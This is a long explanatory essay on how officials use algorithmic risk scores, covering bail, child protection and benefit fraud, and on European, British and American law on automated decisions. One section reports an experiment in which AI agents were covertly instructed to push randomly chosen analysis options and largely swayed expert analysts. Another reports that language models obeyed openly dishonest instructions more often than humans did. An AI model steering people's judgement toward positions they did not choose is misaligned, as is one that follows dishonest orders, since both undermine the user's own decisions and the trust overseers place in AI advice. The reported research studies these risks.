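In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the effects. The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and missed hearings and new crimes also rose. The Intercept reports that the rate of release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that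 such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on imprisonment, and that some judges followed the recommendations far more closely than others.

These judges did not defer to the score. In the months before the law, according to McKay, 90 per cent of cases scored low or moderate, and judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases. But the state had passed the law to reduce the cost of its jails, and it got much less than it wanted because judges kept their discretion.

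Albright asked why some judges changed their decisions. They could already see each defendant's risk level before the June 2011 reform, which added only a recommendation against money bail. If judges had used the tool purely as a source of information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

Albright compared the change in low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look. To estimate this effect, she examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not, so any jump in leniency must come from judges using the level. She estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After allowing for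 the other 20 per cent, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

Albright also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these people are low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, so something other than information was changing the judges' minds.

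The recommendation did not help everyone equally. Albright found that judges departed from it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different regional trends. Part of the disparity may therefore depend on which courts followed the recommendation, though defendants in courts that ignored it were worse off in either case.

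### When officials depart from the score

A judge who overrides a score is deciding for herself, but she may be deciding badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of judges' overrides in bail cases, using methods that allow for not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random ones at preventing crime and missed hearings.

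Moral reasons are a weaker defence for overriding scores here, because the law directed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. A judge who set bail because the defendant would not admit guilt was breaking that rule.

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better. They decide which reports to the county's hotline to investigate, with the help of a predictive tool that gives a score from 1 to 20. For a time after the tool's launch in 2016, a technical fault made it miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural test. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is close to the test of the doctor and the blood test, since the workers resisted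 bad information more than good.

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the county workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. The tool would have investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than white children, and the workers reduced the gap to about 9. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just approving the score, though it does not prove that they chose the right families.

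Unlike a bail judge, the workers heard what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The tool also predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while a worker taking a call wants to know whether the child is safe tonight. Zhang and Coston cite interviews and observations by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that workers' use of the tool depended on what they knew about the case, on pressure from the organisation and on mismatches between what the tool predicted and what they wanted to know. The contrast with the bail judges is suggestive, but the two studies measured different things, and it is easier to correct a faulty score than to improve on a sound one.

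### Experts who did not notice

Unlike a score on a screen, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in conversation with its user) can argue. In October 2026 Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published an experiment on how far such arguments sway experts. In it, 92 per cent of analysts picked the outcome measure their agent favoured.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which fifty analysts, all experienced in working out causes from data, used Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code to judge whether a fictional cooperative's advice scheme for farms was working and whether to expand it. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as how to measure productivity and whether to count every farm or only those in the scheme. Without telling the analysts, the researchers instructed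 each agent to favour one option, picked at random. The agent had to argue for it without distorting the data and give way if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the decisions. That option was chosen at random, so they would have agreed with it about half the time without any influence, which puts *J* at about 0.72. Among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case, 60 per cent switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed.

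Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52 per cent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. An institution will therefore learn little by asking officials whether they decided for themselves.

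The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the scheme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which accounted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). When they made their recommendation, the analysts had numbers and a target for the scheme to meet, but the agents had already influenced the choices that produced those numbers.

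Analysts with an agent also finished sooner, in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for 11 colleagues who chose to work without one. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not be the reason for these differences.

UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes two limits of the experiment. It had only one task, and the researchers had set up the agents to push a position. Agents in ordinary use may push less, and someone who accepts a sound argument for a reasonable option is still thinking. But a coin toss decided which argument each analyst heard. A county that used an agent to help choose between arrests and convictions as its measure of crime could adopt a preference that nobody had chosen, and its staff could sincerely defend it.

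### Why people give way

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experience does not reliably protect people from it. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they had the help. In another study, a false asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, while the agents said they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

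A July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro (also reported by TecnoAndroid) tested deliberately wrong AI suggestions on 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered hard questions and could always say that they did not know. When they saw an AI suggestion, they chose that option much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped. This is strong evidence of automation bias, though workers who handle such cases daily know more than participants facing a question for the first time.

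Albright attributes what happened in Kentucky to judges' fear of blame. A judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame if it goes wrong, but a judge who follows a recommendation can share it with the legislature. Her findings fit this explanation, but she inferred the motive from the pattern of decisions rather than measuring it. She also mentions David Hausman's study of American immigration detention, in which releases fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from a risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the effect of the recommendations alone is unclear.

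There is experimental evidence that advice affects how much others blame the person who decides. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people make real decisions about money after reading advice from a person, advice from an AI system, or none. Other participants could then give up some of their own money to punish the decision-makers. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, those who had followed selfish advice were punished less, and those who had ignored advice to be generous were punished more. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI system made no difference to the punishment.

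If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain and the defendant commits a crime, the public may likewise treat the judge like someone who ignored good advice. The participants in the experiment were punishing selfishness, though, and a judge who makes an honest mistake is not selfish. Participants also held people who had followed selfish AI advice more responsible than people who had followed the same advice from a human, so an official may find it harder to shift blame to a machine than to a colleague.

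If fear of blame does drive judges, the effect of a recommendation depends greatly on whether it is to release or to detain. In Kentucky, the recommendation pushed judges towards release, against their usual incentive to be cautious. A recommendation to detain would reinforce that incentive, and a judge who disagreed would have almost nothing to gain by saying so.

Shortage of time is an obvious explanation, but researchers have measured it less directly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) says a bail hearing lasts two to five minutes, in which a judge has to consider flight, rearrest and the conditions of release. A judge this rushed may rely on the score. But Raji and Liu suggest that overload can also have the opposite effect, since officials who can act on only so many warnings may start ignoring them as they multiply. In their model, officials also lose trust in a tool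 as they see it make mistakes. Bail judges would see only some of those mistakes, because they find out when released defendants offend but not when jailed ones would have behaved. They could come to distrust low scores but still trust high ones. Raji and Liu explore these effects with equations and simulations and have not observed them in a court.

### The loss of skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that people can lose moral skills, as weavers lost manual ones when machines took over their work. She calls this moral deskilling. Like Aristotle, she thinks people acquire practical wisdom by making moral decisions repeatedly and learning from the results. The carer who opened the garden door for a grieving man could judge his distress because she had spent years with distressed people. If a program had controlled the door during those years, she might not have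 known what to do when it failed. Vallor does not think this loss is inevitable, and she allows that well-designed technology could strengthen moral skills.

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum argue in MIT Sloan Management Review that relying on calculation will change people's morality in ways that may be irreversible. They give reasons but no measurements. The nearest measurements concern other skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancer in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

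Spotting a growth mainly takes perception, and a laboratory can confirm whether the answer is right. It is harder to say what would count as a decline in a judge's moral skill, and nobody seems to have followed officials over years to look for one. Moral deskilling among officials is therefore a conjecture, though a reasonable one. It would also be slow, so a trial lasting a few months could easily miss it.

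Courts might first notice the loss of moral skill in new judges. An experienced judge has spent years deciding cases without a score, but one who has seen a score in every case since her first day has never had to form a view alone. If Vallor is right that moral skill depends on practice, a county's judges could depart from the score sensibly in the first decade of its use and hardly at all in the second.

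### Giving orders to a machine

People can also use a machine to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in thirteen studies published in Nature in 2025. In the basic task, participants see a die roll and report the number, and higher reports earn more money. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling it to lie.

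People cheated more when they gave the machine a goal or chose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. Leib and colleagues explain that vagueness gave people an excuse. In further tests, language models carried out openly dishonest instructions far more often than human assistants did, though a specific ban on cheating made them do so less often.

A hospital manager who would never order staff to send suicidal patients home early might set a discharge system to keep more beds free, which could have the same result. Köbis and colleagues ran experiments with small sums of money, and nobody has shown that managers behave this way when lives are at stake. But their finding is a reason to require officials to write down an explicit rule, including the threshold and the weight for each error, rather than just give the system an aim.

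### Arrangements that might preserve judgement

An official could record a decision before seeing the score and then choose whether to change it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two others with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The other designs made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency should expect its staff to complain.

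Deciding first is only a partial safeguard, because 60 per cent of Anthropic's analysts gave up a preference they had already stated when the agent argued against it. A written decision with reasons may be harder to abandon than a passing remark, though nobody has compared the two in a court. Recording a decision before seeing the score also shows how much the score changes it. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this method with 372 Danish doctors, who chose a diagnosis and treatment for imaginary patients with urinary infections both before and after seeing a test result or an AI prediction.

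Institutions could also require officials to give a reason whether they follow or reject the recommendation. Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they departed from it, which made agreeing easier. In a laboratory study from 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students using an automated aid in a simulated flying task made fewer automation bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. But people can copy written reasons. Most of the analysts repeated their agent's arguments, so a judge could easily copy the tool's explanation. A better form would ask for a fact about this defendant that the score does not include, or a statement that the judge looked for one and found nothing.

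A third possibility is to show the score only in some cases, such as those where it seems to help. The best combination that Ben-Michael and colleagues found for Dane County was of this kind, but their estimate assumes that the judge would have treated each score as she did in the trial. Raji and Liu doubt this assumption, because people like to decide consistently and may ignore a tool they seldom see. Suppose a judge follows a tool only if it appears in more than 60 per cent of her cases. A trial that showed it in half of them would find no effect, but she would always follow it if the court then showed it in all of them. Another problem is that a judge who knows that the printout appears only for dangerous defendants can infer from its absence that the score is low.

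The Allegheny fault suggests a test that any institution could run deliberately. Supervisors could give officials old case files with some scores altered and see whether they reject the altered scores more often than the correct ones. An official who accepts both equally often is not checking the scores, even if she feels conscientious. Using old files matters because a false score in a live case could endanger a child.

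Spanish police could find out how much VioGén influences them without withholding a grade from any woman. Each officer would enter a grade before seeing the system's, and the woman would get the protection that went with the higher one. After a few thousand cases, police could see how often officers and the system had disagreed, and which had more often been right about the women who were attacked again.

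## What have governments allowed predictions to decide?

An agency can measure how closely its officials follow a score, but lawmakers and judges have mostly settled for the simpler test of whether a person took part in the decision. European laws strictly limit decisions based "solely" on a prediction and set fewer limits when a person considers the prediction. The rules differ in what they expect of that person.

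### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The article covers any automated use of personal data, from adding up points to machine learning. A program may decide only if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The last exception matters most here because it lets a parliament hand decisions to a program. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law, and states that solely automated decisions should not concern children.

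SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the decisions. If so, she had no claim under Article 22 to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

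The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It ruled that calculating a score is itself a decision when whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on that factual finding. The same score could therefore count as a decision when sent to a bank that relies heavily on it, but not when sent to one that doesn't.

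The case was about credit, but a child-protection office that bought scores from a company and closed nearly every report that scored low would be in much the same position. The CJEU did not ask why banks followed the scores, so the law might treat the score as the decision even if the office's staff would have closed the same reports without it. This would err on the side of protecting children.

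Article 22 allows predictions to advise officials, and to serve as a default as long as officials actually depart from it. If they almost never do, the default counts as replacement and needs one of the three exceptions. The EU's data protection regulators wrote in 2018 guidance that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture. The Law Enforcement Directive, a separate EU law, sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

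### Predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further on crime by banning AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025. The preamble's examples, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 42* page, include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

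In the AI Act, "solely" refers to the evidence behind the prediction, whereas in the GDPR it refers to who makes the decision. Suppose police score Daniel, the 19-year-old with no convictions, from his age, address and unemployment. An officer who reads the score and signs a request to monitor his phone adds a person to the process but no evidence, so the ban should still apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines state that other elements in the assessment take a system outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful. On this reading, police may not use such a score even as advice.

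The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". This exemption resembles Ferzan's view that the state may restrict only people who have begun to carry out a harmful intention, but it is much looser. The European Commission's examples of systems that stay legal include a score for young suspects in custody, and tools that predict reoffending for probation officers, prisons and criminal courts. In each example, an arrest or conviction supplies the verifiable facts, but a past burglary does not show that someone has begun to commit another. A European court may therefore use a tool like COMPAS much as American courts do.

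The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, predictions of administrative offences, or systems for national security. Because the Act covers only AI, it may not apply at all to a simple table of points like the PSA.

Article 5 also bans "social scoring", and the word "solely" does not appear in that ban. It applies when a score based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated part of life. Guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025 give the example of an agency that scores families to find children at risk. The agency uses the parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in many settings, and removes children even over missed doctors' appointments or traffic fines. A caseworker's signature on the removal order should not make this legal, because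 the test is whether the data are relevant and the treatment proportionate.

Most other predictive tools for police, courts and welfare offices count as "high-risk". Their users must appoint overseers who understand a tool's limits, watch for over-reliance on its output and can override it. Officials could still treat the score as advice or as a default, but letting a program decide alone would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

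These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market need not comply until their design changes significantly, but the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for those that public authorities use.

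### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, its rule on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and turned a general ban with narrow exceptions into permission with safeguards. An organisation may now let a program make a significant decision without a special law or the person's consent. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The older restrictions largely remain for sensitive data such as health records, so hospitals gained less freedom than other institutions. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security if a human properly reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

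Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency. Reviewing decisions afterwards works well for some mistakes, such as when a background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor and she needed someone to correct her file. But a man detained on a program's decision has already lost his liberty before anyone listens to him.

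The new Act defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement", which makes it clearer than the GDPR does that a signature alone is not enough. Anyone applying the definition must consider how far profiling produced the decision. However, ministers can regulate what counts as meaningful, so a future minister could decide that a quick look at a screen is enough. The definition also matters less than before, since a decision without meaningful human involvement is now usually legal.

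### Advice in Wisconsin

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The best-known ruling is State v. Loomis (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom COMPAS had rated high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the judge had sentenced him partly for belonging to a group. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records behind his score and that the judge had other grounds for it.

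Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores but forbade them to use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge must explain which other factors support the sentence. The scores must come with written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. One justice wrote separately to stress that courts may consider a score but may not rely on it. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

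The court's rule that scores may only advise judges is less strict than it looks, because the court also said that judges may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. A judge who does that is using the scores to decide who goes to prison, since the people with high scores are left to serve time. The rule is also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said that he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this, although people are bad at telling how much advice has influenced them.

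| Rule | Advice | Default | Replacement | Human involvement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed | Allowed if officials do depart from it | Only by contract, consent or a specific law | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision |
| AI Act, crime predicted from a profile alone | Banned | Banned | Banned | An assessment of facts linked to a crime, which takes the system outside the ban |
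| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Allowed | Allowed | Hard to reconcile with the duty of oversight | A trained overseer who can override the tool |
| UK law since February 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards, less so for sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define |
| State v. Loomis | Allowed with warnings | Not allowed | Not allowed | The judge's own independent reasons |

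### Three government systems

The Dutch tax authority introduced a model to detect childcare benefit fraud in 2013. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reports that the model used non-Dutch nationality as one of its criteria and came to focus on poorer households as it adjusted itself. Officials reviewed the claims it flagged, but an earlier Amnesty investigation found that nobody told them why. Many parents were treated harshly over minor errors or for nothing, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

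The European Commission's guidelines now list a nearly identical system as banned social scoring. In their example, a tax authority sorts parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", stops their benefits, demands repayment and denies them the usual repayment terms. Much of the damage comes from these steps. If a high score had led only to a letter asking for a missing payslip, the same model would have done far less harm, though it would still have singled people out by nationality.

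Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since at least 2013 to score benefit applicants and choose whom to investigate for fraud. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, with Amnesty's support, found that the system disproportionately flagged women, low earners, people without degrees, and people who were born abroad or whose parents were. The Swedish data protection authority opened an investigation. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that the system was suspended in November 2025, and Amnesty describes it as shut down.

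The British project became public when the campaign group Statewatch used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about the Ministry of Justice's "homicide prediction project", according to Engadget's *UK is going full Minority Report with ‘murder prediction’ research*. Statewatch said the ministry had used police data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, apparently including details of mental health, addiction and disability. The ministry replied that the project was only research, used data on convicted offenders, and aimed to understand which people on probation might go on to commit serious violence. It promised a report "in due course", but none seems to have appeared. There is no public sign that officials have used the tool on anyone.

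Murder is so rare that even with a good tool, most warnings would be wrong. If 1 in 1,000 people on probation would kill someone, the test from the earlier example of a rare harm would be wrong about more than 99 of every 100 people it flagged. Such predictions might help probation staff decide whom to visit more often, but they could not justify locking anyone up.

### The call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International asked governments to prohibit predictive, profiling and risk-assessment systems in law enforcement, social security and migration, "regardless of human involvement in the final decision". The ban would cover simple rule-based systems as well as AI. One of the systems Amnesty has in mind is Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme that used no AI, had no compliance officer checking its results, and wrongly accused about 400,000 benefit claimants of misreporting their income.

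Amnesty gives three reasons why human review is not enough. The unequal treatment has already happened by the time a reviewer opens the file. Checking some groups more than others produces records that seem to confirm the suspicion against them. And nobody has solved automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a system's output too much.

The first two reasons hold even if reviewers are perfect. Suppose that 2 per cent of claimants commit fraud in each of two groups of 1,000. A system flags 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second, but within each group it identifies fraud no better than chance. Investigators who never make a mistake will find 6 frauds in the first group and 2 in the second, and will also investigate 294 innocent people in the first and 98 in the second. The agency will have recorded three times as much fraud in the first group, although the rates are the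 same.

Governments defend risk profiling as more consistent and objective than officials' choices, and as a cheaper way to fight crime, fraud and irregular migration with limited staff. The European Commission accepts that checking whether benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim, and that agencies may score claimants for fraud using relevant, lawfully collected data. France's family benefits agency scores recipients in households totalling 32 million people. It published its current code in January 2026, while a challenge by Amnesty and other groups was before the country's highest administrative court. The same month, the British government announced £140 million for AI in policing, though part of that pays for facial recognition, which identifies people rather than forecasting what they will do.

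Amnesty replies that governments have published very little evidence that these systems work. It surveyed 133 academic publications and concluded that nobody can reliably predict crime or benefit fraud by individuals. That conclusion is too strong, because structured tools do sort people into higher and lower risk of violence. Amnesty itself cites a finding of "reasonable performance" for VioGén, Spain's domestic violence system, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.8.

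One of Amnesty's figures on VioGén is also weaker than it looks. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or non-specific risk grade. But a later audit found that the system rated only 3 per cent of women as medium or high risk. If the share was similar in 2014, random grading would probably also have put 14 or 15 of the 15 in the lower grades. The figure is a good reason to lower the threshold for protection, but it does not show that officers would protect women better without VioGén. A ban on risk assessment in policing would probably remove the system, along with schemes like Kentucky's, in which a good score gets people out of jail without waiting for a judge.

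Amnesty's argument is therefore strongest for benefit fraud, where a flag can only burden the claimant and agencies have other ways to choose whom to check. An agency could pick some or all of its cases by lottery. It would then learn whether its scores find more fraud than random selection does, and its records would no longer depend entirely on whom the system flagged.

### A judgement or a signature

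*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" in that article as a long-standing concern. Read literally, the word protects people very little, because an agency could comply by paying someone to click "approve". The SCHUFA judgment and the British definition both reject this reading. On paper, European and British law now require the involvement of a person who could have decided otherwise.

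Claimants still have to prove that the official did no more than sign. A mother whose benefits stop sees an official's name on a letter, but the agency holds the figures that would show whether officials ever depart from the score. Even with those figures, a high rate of agreement would not show whether officials deferred to the score or reached the same conclusion themselves. The CJEU could rely on a court's finding about how banks behave, but claimants will seldom have anything similar. Legislators could shift this burden by requiring agencies to publish how often officials depart from a score, and how they respond when given old files with altered scores.

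Even a conscientious reviewer may not notice that a tool is faulty. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and that the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. A rule about who decides does not address such errors. The Swedish system stopped after journalists worked out whom it was flagging. An inspector who checked only that a person decided each case would have had no reason to object to either system.
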